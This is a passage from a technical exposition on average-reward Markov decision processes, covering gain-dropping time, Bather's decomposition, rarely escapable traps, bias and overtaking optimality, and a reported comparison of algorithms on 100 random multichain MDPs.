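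For example, if the agent takes the paid route with probability $q$, its gain is $0.98 + 0.01\,q$. The derivative is 0.01 whatever the route's price, so the method keeps raising $q$. In a unichain MDP, every action leads to the same gain, and the transient part of the gradient vanishes. In the careful and reckless example from the previous section, exact gradient ascent would therefore leave a policy's initial 50% chance of being reckless unchanged.

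### Navigation and the gain-dropping time

Zurek and Chen split a multichain problem into two parts that correspond to the two equations. The navigation problem is to steer toward the best recurrent class, and the recurrent problem is to earn as much as possible once there. To measure how hard the navigation problem is, they count the actions that lower the best attainable gain. An action $a$ in state $s$ is gain-dropping if

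$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, g^*(s') < g^*(s).$$

The gain-dropping time of a policy is the expected number of gain-dropping actions it takes over an infinite run, from the worst starting state. The gain-dropping time of an MDP is the largest gain-dropping time of any policy.

In the two-route example, the free route is gain-dropping because it lowers the attainable gain from 0.99 to 0.98. The agent can take it only once, so the gain-dropping time is 1.

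The gain-dropping time can be much longer if the agent has many chances to take a risk. Suppose a robot on a ledge chooses at every step between a safe path that gives a reward of 0.9 and a shortcut that gives a reward of 1. The shortcut drops the robot into a trap with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns it to the ledge. The best attainable gain on the ledge is 0.9, which the robot gets by always taking the safe path. Using the shortcut once lowers the best attainable gain to 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991. A robot that always takes the shortcut uses it 1,000 times on average before falling, so the gain-dropping time is 1,000 and the robot's gain is 0.

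The shortcut has the higher expected total reward for about the first 215 steps. After that, the growing probability that the robot has already fallen outweighs the extra 0.1 per step. Choosing by average reward avoids this risk, which seems negligible at each step but makes a fall certain in the long run.

The gain-dropping time is finite in every finite MDP. All states in a recurrent class have the same best attainable gain, because the process can get from any of them to any other. A policy can therefore take gain-dropping actions only in transient states, where it spends a finite expected time.

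Zurek and Chen also bound the gain-dropping time when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best attainable gain then starts at no more than 1, never rises in expectation and cannot fall below 0. If each gain-dropping action lowers it by at least $\Delta$ in expectation, a policy can take at most $1/\Delta$ such actions on average. For the ledge, $\Delta$ is 0.0009 and the bound is about 1,111, not far above the true value of 1,000.

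They use the measure to bound how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best gain:

$$\max_s \big(g^*(s) - g^\pi(s)\big) \;\le\; D_\pi\,\delta_\pi + e_\pi .$$

Here $D_\pi$ is the policy's gain-dropping time, $\delta_\pi$ is the largest drop any of its steps causes, and $e_\pi$ is its largest error in the second equation for a chosen $h$. With a suitable $h$, the last term is zero in both examples and the bound is exact. It gives 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for the free route and 1,000 × 0.0009 = 0.9 for the robot that always takes the shortcut.

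Zurek and Chen had earlier measured difficulty by the longest expected time that any policy spends in transient states. By that measure, a machine that takes 1,000 steps to warm up is as difficult as the ledge, although it cannot end up in the wrong place. Its gain-dropping time is 0, as in any MDP with a constant optimal gain. Zurek and Chen wanted a measure that does not count such harmless delays, and using gain-dropping time gives their planning algorithm a better guarantee: after a number of iterations proportional to $n$, its shortfall in gain is at most proportional to the gain-dropping time plus one, divided by $n$. But gain-dropping time does not count harmful delays either. For example, the reckless action loses 1,000,000 but is not gain-dropping.

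### Bather's decomposition

To use the equations, an algorithm must work out $g^*$ for the whole MDP at once. Yu and Heidt instead break the MDP level by level into the regions where a process could settle, using a decomposition that John Bather introduced in 1973.

1. Find every set of states that no policy can leave and within which the agent can get from any state to any other. These are the regions of level 0.
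2. Set aside the states from which the process is certain to end up in one of those regions, whatever the policy. These states are transient under every policy.
3. In the states that remain, forbid all actions that could lead outside them, and repeat the procedure to find the regions of level 1. Continue until no states remain.

In the two-route example, the trap and the good state are both regions of level 0, and the start is a transient state. In the ledge example, only the trap has level 0. The ledge does not necessarily lead there, because the robot can keep to the safe path. Forbidding the shortcut turns the ledge into a region of level 1.

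Every recurrent class of every stationary policy lies inside one of these regions, and for each region some policy makes all of its states recurrent. The regions therefore contain exactly the states that the agent can keep visiting forever. Within a region, the agent can reach any state from any other without leaving, so the best gain from staying there is the same for every starting state in the region. A learning algorithm for communicating MDPs can estimate this gain.

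The agent must still decide where to settle. Yu and Heidt follow earlier work by Paul Schweitzer and Katsuhisa Ohno and shrink each region to a single state. There the agent can stop and receive the region's best gain as a one-time reward, or leave through one of the region's exits if it has any. Every action except stopping gives a reward of 0. The best expected total reward from a state equals its $g^*$.

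On the ledge, stopping yields 0.9, and trying the shortcut once before stopping yields 0.8991 in expectation. In the two-route example, stopping yields 0 in the trap and 1 in the good state, and the routes differ only in their probabilities of reaching each state. The loss of 1,000,000 does not appear in this reduced problem.

Ignoring the reward lost on the way simplifies the computation without changing the gain, but it can produce policies that lose reward needlessly at the start. Yu and Heidt illustrate this with a region of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Cycling through them has a gain of 2/3, but an exit from $s_1$ leads to a state with a gain of 1, so the agent should leave. From $s_2$, it can step directly to $s_1$ for a reward of $-K$, or go through $s_3$ and collect 2 on the way. Minimizing the number of steps to the exit leads the agent to take the direct step. It then collects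 $K + 2$ less than it would have through $s_3$, but its gain is 1 on both routes, however large $K$ is.

A better choice of path inside the region would solve that problem, but not the one in their next example. There, an agent can stay in its current state or leave for another, and the reward in either state is 0 forever. Leaving brings a single reward of +1 in one version of the example and −1 in the other. The reduced problem is the same in both versions, so no method that solves only the reduced problem can choose correctly in both. Yu and Heidt therefore add two more algorithms that take early rewards into account, and they compare the results in the experiments described in the section on bias.

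The decomposition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Yu and Heidt count this as an advantage, because the regions stay the same when the probabilities change. But it also means a trap with even a tiny chance of escape is not a closed region.

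## Traps that can be escaped, but only rarely

Suppose that at each step in the trap of the two-route example, the agent has a small probability $e$ of moving to the good state, where it stays. A state the agent can leave is not strictly a trap, so we can call it a leaky trap. The free route still leads to the leaky trap with probability 0.02.

The free route has a gain of 0.98 if $e = 0$, as before, but a gain of 1 if $e$ is any positive number. With a positive $e$, the agent is certain to get out eventually, so the leaky trap is a transient state and the absorption formula gives all the weight to the good state. Wang and Atia describe the same jump in a simpler case, where the agent starts in a state with reward 0 and moves to a permanent reward of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. The gain is 1 for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$.

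A stay in the leaky trap lasts $1/e$ steps on average and loses a reward of 1 per step, so the free route has an expected loss of $0.02/e$. For $e = 10^{-12}$, this loss is $2 \times 10^{10}$, or 20,000 times what the reckless agent lost, but it does not affect the gain.

The leak also changes the choice between the two routes. Both now have a gain of 1, so the average reward criterion ranks them equally, even though their total rewards differ. Taking the safer route reduces reward by 1,000,000 but avoids an expected loss of $0.01/e$. The safer route is therefore much better when $e = 10^{-12}$, where the expected loss is $10^{10}$, but worse when $e = 10^{-6}$, where it is only 10,000.

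### Two limits in a different order

Over the first $T$ steps after the choice, the free route has an expected average reward of

$$A(T,e) = 1 - 0.02\cdot\frac{1-(1-e)^T}{eT}.$$

The fraction is the expected share of those steps that an agent spends in the leaky trap if it starts there. The agent is still inside after $t$ steps with probability $(1-e)^t$, and adding these probabilities over $T$ steps gives the expected number of steps in the trap, $(1-(1-e)^T)/e$.

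If $T$ is fixed and $e$ shrinks to 0, the fraction tends to 1 and the average to 0.98. If $e$ is fixed and $T$ grows, the fraction tends to 0 and the average to 1. The gain uses the second order, in which $T$ goes to infinity for a fixed $e$ before $e$ can go to 0. However small $e$ is, an infinite run is longer than $1/e$. For any finite $T$, the average changes smoothly with $e$, with no jump.

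Discounting also removes the jump. According to *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), the discounted return is always continuous in the transition probabilities, while the average return need not be. With an effective horizon of $H$ steps, the fraction in the formula becomes roughly $1/(1+eH)$. For $H = 10^6$ and $e = 10^{-12}$, the free route's discounted value per step is 0.98000002, almost exactly the same as if the trap were permanent.

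$T$ can also go to infinity while $e$ goes to 0. Freidlin and Koralov (2016), in *Metastable distributions of Markov chains with rare transitions*, show that the result then depends on how fast the running time grows compared with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ controls how rare the transitions are. They divide the combinations of running time and $\varepsilon$ into a finite number of regions, each with its own limiting distribution over the states. On the free route, the probability of being in the leaky trap at step $T$ tends to 0.02 if $T$ grows much more slowly than $1/e$, and to 0 if $T$ grows much faster. In between, when $T = c/e$ for some constant $c$, it tends to $0.02\exp(-c)$.

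### How long a run has to be

In practice, then, whether an agent can recover depends on how the length of its run compares with $1/e$.

| Length of run | Chance that a trapped agent has escaped | Expected average on the free route |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01/e$ | 1% | 0.9801 |
| $0.1/e$ | 9.5% | 0.9810 |
| $1/e$ | 63% | 0.9874 |
| $10/e$ | over 99.99% | 0.9980 |
| $100/e$ | almost 100% | 0.9998 |

A machine that takes one step per second for ten years takes about $3.2 \times 10^8$ steps. If $e = 10^{-6}$, it spends less than twelve days in the leaky trap on average and has plenty of time to recover. If $e = 10^{-8}$, the average stay is about three years, and a machine that falls in at the start has a 96% chance of getting out within the ten years. If $e = 10^{-12}$, the average stay is about 32,000 years and the chance is about 0.03%. For practical purposes this last trap is permanent, but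 the gain is 1 in all three cases.

Yu and Heidt describe a guarantee that an agent in a communicating MDP can always undo a mistake, but the guarantee does not limit how long this takes.

Testing may not reveal which kind of trap an agent is in. Betz and Le Roux (2014), in *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains*, explain that over short periods, a chain with very rare transitions looks like one that has settled in a small part of its state space, and that simulation fails to estimate long-run shares of time when the transitions are too rare. Suppose a tester watches trapped robots for a billion steps. A single escape would show that the gain is 1. If none escapes, the tester can be 95% confident that $e$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, but no number of steps without an escape can show that $e$ is 0 and the gain is therefore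 0.98.

So far, the leak has only produced ties, but a rare transition can also make a policy with very poor short-term results the only optimal one. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives an example. In one state, the agent can either collect 1/2 at every step or collect nothing and wait for a transition that happens with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. After the transition, it can collect 1 at every step. The best gain is 1/2 if $\varepsilon = 0$ and 1 if $\varepsilon > 0$, so an agent that maximizes the gain waits whenever the transition is possible, however unlikely it is.

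Waiting has the higher expected total reward only in runs longer than about $1.6/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ and one step per second, that is about 50,000 years. If a machine runs for only ten years and waits, it will almost certainly earn nothing.

### Falling back in

Now suppose that the agent can also fall back into the leaky trap from the good state, with probability $q$ per step. It then moves between the two forever. In the long run, it must enter the trap as often as it leaves. If $f$ is the fraction of time it spends inside, then $f e = (1-f)\,q$, and therefore

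$$f = \frac{q}{q+e}.$$

The gain is $1-f = e/(q+e)$, whichever route the agent took at the start.

| Entry probability $q$ | Escape probability $e$ | Average stay in the trap | Fraction of time in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^6$ steps | 0.5 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ steps | 0.5 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^6$ steps | 0.0099 |

The share of time the agent spends in the trap depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $e$. Dividing both by a million makes each stay inside or outside the trap a million times longer, but does not change that share.

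In the second row, the gain is 0.5, but a ten-year machine that starts in the good state will almost certainly average 1 per step, because it has only about a 0.03% chance of falling into the trap in that time. For small $q$ and $e$, a result by Freidlin and Koralov implies that the fraction $f$ is a good guide once the run is much longer than the average time between moves, which is half of $1/q + 1/e$. In the first row, this average is $10^6$ steps, and a ten-year run is more than 300 times as long. In the second row, it is $10^{12}$ steps, which is far longer than the run.

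Knowing that both probabilities are tiny is also not enough to determine the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in the trap. Betz and Le Roux use a two-state chain whose transition probabilities are different powers of $\varepsilon$. If the agent enters the trap with probability $\varepsilon$ and escapes with probability $\varepsilon^2$, the fraction of time inside tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the two probabilities are swapped, it tends to 0.

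### When the gain jumps

Paul Schweitzer found in 1968 that the long-run shares of time in $P_\pi^*$ change continuously, without such jumps, under a small change in the transition probabilities if and only if the number of recurrent classes stays the same (Ejov, Filar and Spieksma, 2006, *Continuity properties of regularly perturbed fundamental matrices*).

Without re-entry, the process has two recurrent classes when $e = 0$, the trap and the good state, but only one when $e > 0$, so the gain jumps at $e = 0$. With a fixed re-entry probability $q > 0$, there is always one recurrent class, which is the trap alone when $e = 0$ and the trap and the good state together when $e > 0$. As $e$ falls to 0, the long-run fraction of time in the trap, $q/(q+e)$, rises smoothly to 1 and the gain falls smoothly to 0.

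Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, present Schweitzer's example, in which each of two states leads to the other with probability $\varepsilon/2$ per step. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the process spends half its time in each state, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ it never leaves the state where it started. They call such a change singular, and call a change regular if its effect fades as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

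Changing a policy also changes the transition probabilities, so it too can make the gain jump. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) warn in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a small change in the policy can change the average reward drastically. Suppose the robot on the ledge takes the shortcut with probability $p$ at each step and the safe path otherwise. If $p = 0$, its gain is 0.9. For any $p > 0$, it is certain to fall eventually, so its gain is 0, even if $p = 10^{-9}$ and it stays on the ledge for $10^{12}$ steps on average.

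Lee and Ryu show that the gain is continuous among policies that give every action a positive probability, so it can jump only where some action's probability reaches 0. They restrict their algorithms to these policies and point out that neural networks with a softmax output layer also produce only such policies, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 0.

On the ledge, this restriction removes the jump and the only policy with a gain of 0.9. Every positive policy has a gain of 0 there. Lee and Ryu guarantee a result close to the best positive policy, so on the ledge they guarantee only a gain close to 0. Over ten years, though, a robot with $p = 10^{-9}$ has a 99.97% chance of staying on the ledge and earning about 0.9 per step.

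In a unichain MDP, the number of recurrent classes never changes, so the gain is continuous in the policy.

### Permanent or merely very long

Suppose a robot might fall into a ravine, and two designers have to choose its escape probability $e$. One chooses 0 because the robot cannot climb out. The other chooses $10^{-12}$ because a flood might someday carry it out. Their models make almost identical predictions for the next ten years. But a robot that maximizes gain would give up any finite reward to make a fall slightly less likely under the first model, while under the second a fall has no effect on its gain.

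Designers usually have only estimates of the transition probabilities, as Avrachenkov and colleagues note, and hope that small errors have small effects. Here, an error of $10^{-12}$ can change the gain from 0.98 to 1, while raising $e$ from $10^{-12}$ to 1/2 leaves it unchanged. A designer can also deliberately model a disaster as permanent, as a later section discusses.

It can be hard to tell which transitions are impossible. Fruit and colleagues note that designers often include states that the agent can never reach. In a standard test problem with a taxi, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination are unreachable from any starting state. Their learning algorithm assumes that the agent cannot reach an unvisited state through an action it has tried many times, but the algorithm reconsiders this assumption from time to time. Rounding $e$ down to 0 in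 the same way would turn the leaky trap back into a permanent one and restore the gain of 0.98.

The opposite approach is to make every transition possible. In an example from Ejov and colleagues, the agent has a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of jumping to a state chosen at random instead of making its normal transition. On the free route with a permanent trap, this lowers the gain from 0.98 to about 0.66, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Random jumps now take the agent out of the trap and back into it, and the gain depends on how often each happens.

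A designer who is unsure about $e$ could instead give a range and plan for the worst case. The free route's worst-case gain is 0.98 if the range is 0 to $10^{-6}$, but 1 if it is $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the range helps only if it includes 0.

Sometimes the range contains no worst case. In an example from *Beyond discounted returns*, an agent waits in a state with a reward of 0 and leaves it with probability $\alpha$ per step. When it leaves, it goes to a permanent reward of −1 with probability $1-\alpha$ and to a permanent reward of 0 with probability $\alpha$. The long-run average is $-(1-\alpha)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, so it approaches −1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0. But at $\alpha = 0$ the agent never leaves, so the average is 0. A designer who rounds $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ down to 0 therefore changes the average from −0.999999 to 0.

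## Bias: counting what happens before the process settles

The careful and reckless actions have the same gain, but their total rewards stay 1,000,000 apart forever. A policy's bias captures this gap. It is the total by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its own gain, summed over all time:

$$h^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_s^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(S_t,A_t) - g^\pi(S_t)\big)\right].$$

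In most chains, the expected reward soon gets close to the gain, so later terms add almost nothing and the sum converges. Careful's rewards are 0, 1, 1, … and its gain is 1, so the differences are −1, 0, 0, …, which sum to a bias of −1. For reckless, the differences are −1,000,001, 0, 0, … and the bias is −1,000,001. The second state has a bias of 0 because an agent that starts there earns the gain at every step.

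Once the process has settled, the expected total reward after $T$ steps is roughly the bias plus $T$ times the gain. This formula is exact for careful and reckless, whose totals are $T - 1$ and $T - 1{,}000{,}001$.

For larger chains, it is easier to compute the bias from an equation that looks one step ahead:

$$h^\pi(s) + g^\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) + \sum_{s'} p_\pi(s'|s)\,h^\pi(s').$$

This equation has many solutions, since adding the same constant to every $h^\pi(s)$ gives another one. Cao and Zhang (2005), in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, define the bias as the solution whose long-run average is 0 from every starting state.

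In the four-state chain, the rewards are 0 in C and 3 in D, and the gain is 2. The equation for C is $h(C) = 0 - 2 + h(D)$, so D's bias is 2 higher than C's. The process spends 1/3 of its time in C and 2/3 in D, and the bias weighted by these shares must average 0, so $h(C) = -4/3$ and $h(D) = 2/3$. If each step in A has a reward of −1,000,000 and each step in B has a reward of 0, the bias of A is about −2,000,007. This includes the full expected loss of 2,000,000 in A, which has no effect on the gain.

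### Chains that alternate forever

The sum in the definition does not always converge. Suppose a chain alternates between a low state with a reward of 0 and a high state with a reward of 2, so the gain is 1. If the chain starts in the low state, the differences between reward and gain are −1, +1, −1, +1, …, and the partial sums alternate between −1 and 0.

The averages of these partial sums do converge, to −1/2. This limit of averages is a Cesàro limit. It equals the ordinary limit whenever the ordinary limit exists, so using it extends the definition of bias to periodic chains without changing it for other chains. The bias is −1/2 from the low state and +1/2 from the high one.

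Cao and Zhang also give a matrix formula that covers both cases:

$$h^\pi = (I - P_\pi + P_\pi^*)^{-1}(r_\pi - g^\pi).$$

For the alternating chain, it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3/2 & -1/2\\ -1/2 & 3/2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} -1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 1/4\\ 1/4 & 3/4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2\\ 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

### Bias in the discounted value

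Bias also appears in the discounted value when the discount factor is close to 1. Split each expected reward into the gain and the difference from the gain. The gain adds $g + \gamma g + \gamma^2 g + \dots = g/(1-\gamma)$, and the discounted sum of the differences approaches the bias as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Therefore

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + h^\pi(s) + \varepsilon(\gamma),$$

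where $\varepsilon(\gamma)$ tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. These are the leading terms of a Laurent series, whose later terms the next section covers. For the four-state chain, starting from C, the first two terms are already accurate at $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Discount factor | Gain term | Gain term plus bias | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18.667 | 18.621 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 198.667 | 198.662 |
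| 0.999 | 2,000 | 1,998.667 | 1,998.666 |

Multiplying the discounted value by $1-\gamma$ turns the first term into the gain and shrinks the bias term to 0 as $\gamma \to 1$. The scaled value therefore converges to the gain, which is unaffected by any finite early loss, however large.

The bias is the first term in which a finite loss shows up. If a policy loses $L$ at step $k$ and then carries on as before, its discounted value falls by $\gamma^k L$, which tends to $L$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The gain stays the same and the bias falls by $L$, whether the loss comes at step 1 or step 1,000,000.

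### Finding a bias-optimal policy

A policy is bias optimal if it is gain optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state. Every finite MDP has a bias-optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary.

Bias optimality breaks the tie between careful and reckless in favor of careful. It also gives a sensible answer for the leaky trap, where both routes have a gain of 1. If the choice itself takes one step and the escape probability is $e$, the free route has a bias of $-1 - 0.02/e$ and the paid route a bias of $-1{,}000{,}001 - 0.01/e$. The paid route is better exactly when $e$ is below $10^{-8}$.

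To find a bias-optimal policy, an algorithm can add a third equation to the two nested equations for the gain. Let $h^*(s)$ be the highest bias of any gain-optimal policy, and let $B^*(s)$ be the set of actions that attain the maximum in the second equation when $h = h^*$. The third equation is

$$h^*(s) + w(s) = \max_{a \in B^*(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,w(s').$$

It has the same form as the second equation, except that the reward in state $s$ is $-h^*(s)$ and the gain is 0. Cao and Zhang call the new unknown $w$ the bias offset.

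Two equations are not enough, as the earlier example from Yu and Heidt shows. An agent in state $x$ can stay or leave for state $z$, and the only reward is +1 for leaving. Then $h^*(x) = 1$ and $h^*(z) = 0$. In the second equation, leaving is worth 1 + 0 = 1. Staying is also worth 0 + 1 = 1, because an agent that stays for one step can still collect the reward later, although an agent that stays forever never collects it.

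At $x$, the third equation becomes $1 + w(x) = \max\{w(x), w(z)\}$. Since $w(x)$ cannot equal $1 + w(x)$, the maximum must be $w(z)$, so the agent leaves. If the reward for leaving is $-1$ instead, then $h^*(x) = 0$, and the second equation already rules out leaving.

Cao and Zhang solve the equations by policy iteration, following work by Arthur Veinott from the 1960s. The algorithm starts with any gain-optimal policy and computes its bias and bias offset. It then searches the actions that preserve the optimal gain for one that does better in the second equation, or that ties there and does better in the third. Each change of policy either raises the bias or leaves it the same and raises the offset, so the algorithm never repeats a policy. Since there are finitely many policies, it stops at a bias-optimal one.

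### Why only policies with equal gains can be compared

If two policies have gains $g$ and $g'$ and biases $h$ and $h'$, their expected totals after $T$ steps differ by roughly

$$T\,(g - g') + (h - h').$$

The difference in bias is the lasting gap in total reward only if the gains are equal. Otherwise, the first term eventually outweighs it.

Choosing by bias alone can favor a policy with a lower gain. Of the two routes past a permanent trap, the free route has a gain of 0.98 and a bias of −0.98, and the paid route has a gain of 0.99 and a bias of −1,000,000.99. The free route has the higher bias, but the paid route has the higher expected total after about $10^8$ steps. A policy that earns nothing at any step has a bias of 0, which is higher than the bias of careful.

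Cao and Zhang derive a formula for the difference between two policies' biases, and it holds only when the policies have equal gains. This condition complicates experiments because learning algorithms often produce policies whose gains differ slightly.

### When there is no clear early phase

In the simplest problems, the agent has choices only in transient states, and every policy leads to the same absorbing state. Lewis and Puterman explain that the bias-optimal policy is then the one with the highest expected total reward before absorption. They warn that bias optimality is harder to interpret when different policies have different recurrent classes, or when all states are recurrent.

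Suppose an agent chooses once whether to settle in a room with a reward of 1 at every step or in the alternating pair of states, which it enters at the low state. Going to the room gives an immediate reward of 0, and going to the pair gives 0.3. Both choices have a gain of 1.

The agent earns more before settling if it goes to the pair, but the bias is higher if it goes to the room. The room's bias is 0 − 1 = −1, while the pair's is 0.3 − 1 − 1/2 = −1.2. The extra −1/2 comes from entering the cycle at its low point. So when policies settle in different places, ranking them by reward before settling can give a different order from ranking them by bias, because bias also depends on where the process enters the recurrent class.

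Even when every state is recurrent, so that no reward comes before the process settles, policies with equal gains can have different biases. Suppose a robot repeatedly prepares a package and then delivers it in one step for a reward of 3. Express preparation takes one step and costs 1. Ordinary preparation costs nothing but succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step, so it takes two steps on average. The gain is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 with express preparation and 3/3 = 1 with ordinary preparation.

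| Preparation | Time spent preparing | Bias when preparing | Bias when ready to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 2/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 |

Ordinary preparation has a bias that is 1/3 higher in both states. Cao and Zhang prove that when all states are recurrent under every policy, the biases of two gain-optimal policies differ by the same amount in every state. They also show that finding the bias-optimal policy is itself an average reward problem, in which the reward is the negative of any gain-optimal policy's bias.

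The reason is timing. For both kinds of preparation, being ready to deliver is worth 2 more than having to prepare, since the reward of 3 is only one step away. At a random moment, a robot that uses ordinary preparation is more likely to have already collected its last reward than one that uses the other kind, so its average total so far is slightly higher. This has nothing to do with an early loss, so a higher bias does not always mean that a policy avoids one.

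### Overtaking optimality

A more direct way to break ties in the gain is to compare total rewards as time passes. Let $V_T^\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward over the first $T$ steps. A policy $\pi^*$ is overtaking optimal if, for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\big(V_T^{\pi^*}(s) - V_T^{\pi}(s)\big) \ge 0.$$

In other words, after enough steps, its total is at least as high as any other policy's, up to a margin that shrinks to 0. Careful meets this condition because it is ahead of reckless by 1,000,000 at every step.

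An overtaking-optimal policy may not exist. The totals for the room and the alternating pair are as follows.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Alternating pair | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The pair is ahead by 0.3 after every odd number of steps and the room by 0.7 after every even number, so neither stays ahead. Choosing at random between them does not help.

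Averaging solves this problem, as it did for the bias of a periodic chain. The room's lead is −0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half, so its average lead is 0.2, which is the difference between the two biases. A policy is average-overtaking optimal if its average lead over every other policy is at least 0 in the limit. Yu and Heidt point out that every bias-optimal policy has this property, so every finite MDP has at least one such policy.

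The comparison covers policies that change over time as well as stationary ones. The gain-optimal agent from an earlier section earns 0 instead of 1 at every perfect square. Its total falls further and further behind the total of an agent that always earns 1, so it is not optimal under average overtaking.

If neither of two stationary policies produces a periodic chain, averaging is unnecessary. Each policy's expected total reward approaches $T$ times its gain plus its bias. If the gains are equal, the policy with the higher bias has the higher expected total for all sufficiently large $T$.

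### Early learning methods

The equations above require known transition probabilities and rewards. *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* (Mahadevan, 1996) presents an algorithm that learns a model of them and uses it to find a bias-optimal policy.

Mahadevan tested the algorithm on an admission control problem, in which a controller decides whether to let each arriving job join a queue. The bias-optimal method used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimized only gain.

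It is hard to tell how far this result carries over to other problems. *Bias optimality in controlled queueing systems* (1998) analyzes a standard version of the problem with a single server. In that version, every stationary policy that is gain optimal and satisfies the optimality equation admits jobs until the queue reaches some limit. At most two limits can tie, and they are always consecutive, such as 7 and 8. Among these policies, bias can determine at most whether to admit one more job, a much smaller difference than that between a careful policy and a reckless one.

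Dewanto and Gallagher developed a policy gradient method in 2021 that maximizes the gain first and then the bias. They knew of only one earlier form of Q-learning that could find policies that do this. It was also by Mahadevan, and it was not guaranteed to converge because the equations are nested.

A two-state example from Martin Puterman's textbook motivates the method. In state 1, the agent can take a reward of 10 and move to state 2, where it loses 1 at every step forever. Or it can take a reward of 5 and move to state 2 with probability 1/2, choosing again if it stays. Every policy has a gain of −1. Repeatedly taking 5 also brings in a total of 10 on average, but it delays the move to state 2 by an average of one step, so its bias is 12 rather than 11. An agent that maximizes discounted reward prefers to take 5 only if its discount factor is above 10/11.

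Dewanto and Gallagher note that such a threshold is difficult to estimate when the environment's dynamics are unknown. Setting the discount factor extremely close to 1 is risky, because limited numerical precision can then hide differences due to the bias. Their method uses no discount factor. Once the gain seems to have stopped improving, the method switches to optimizing the bias and adds a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that keeps the policy in the gain-optimal region. The theory assumes a unichain MDP without periodic chains, so it does not cover agents that can end up in different recurrent classes.

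### A test on 100 multichain MDPs

Yu and Heidt (October 2026) study the multichain case. They compare their base algorithm, which uses Bather's decomposition and ignores rewards earned on the way to a region's exit, with two algorithms that build on its results.

The relative-value algorithm approximately solves the two nested equations for the whole MDP. The second equation includes the rewards along each route, so those rewards affect which policies the algorithm produces.

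The bias algorithm also approximates the third equation. It first subtracts the estimated optimal gain from every reward and runs Q-learning with a discount factor close to 1. The subtraction removes the gain term from the expansion, so the discounted values approach the optimal bias instead of growing without limit. The algorithm then keeps only the actions that look nearly best and runs the base algorithm on them, with the negative of the estimated bias as the reward.

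A discount factor close enough to 1 would identify a bias-optimal policy without the second stage, but random errors in the learned values can easily hide the small differences this relies on. For the agent that can collect +1 by leaving state $x$, leaving now is worth 1 and leaving one step later is worth 0.99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma = 0.9999$, the difference is only 0.0001. A small test with noisy rewards and five random seeds supported using the second stage.

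For the main experiment, Yu and Heidt generated 100 random MDPs with 20 to 147 states each. They deliberately included regions where staying and leaving give the same gain, and 98 of the MDPs had at least one. In 77, the best attainable gain depended on the starting state. They ran every algorithm for 750,000 iterations and used the true model to compute an exact bias-optimal policy as a benchmark.

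The study measured the share of starting states from which each policy came within 0.01 of the best attainable gain. It also measured each policy's expected total reward before the process entered a recurrent class.

| Algorithm | Gain | Reward before settling |
|---|---|---|
| Base | optimal from about 96% of states, the highest share | much worse than the other two |
| Relative-value | slightly lower share than the bias algorithm | best of the three |
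| Bias | close behind the base algorithm | close to the relative-value algorithm and the benchmark |

The base algorithm's poor average comes from very large losses in some MDPs. In the worst case, its mean reward before settling was about −1,380. It went through several states with rewards between −8 and −5 per step to reach the exits in as few steps as possible. The benchmark policy took other paths through the same regions, with rewards as high as +10 per step.

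The other two algorithms avoided these losses but were gain optimal from slightly fewer states. The relative-value algorithm fell short in gain more often, by small amounts, while the bias algorithm fell short less often but occasionally by more. Yu and Heidt suspect approximation errors but have not confirmed this. They consider the bias algorithm a good compromise.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long the agent runs. If a policy avoids a loss of 1,380 at the start but has a gain 0.01 lower, it stays ahead for 138,000 steps (about 38 hours at one step per second) and then falls behind.

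The reward before settling is also only a rough substitute for the bias. Yu and Heidt chose it because the policies had different gains, and they leave a direct comparison of biases to future work. The measure does not subtract the gain, so a policy can raise its score by staying longer in transient states that earn 1 per step, even if it would earn 2 per step after settling. The largest failures are too big for this effect to explain, but the effect makes the small difference between the other two algorithms hard to interpret. Yu and Heidt call the results preliminary and are preparing a more extensive evaluation.

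## n-discount and Blackwell optimality

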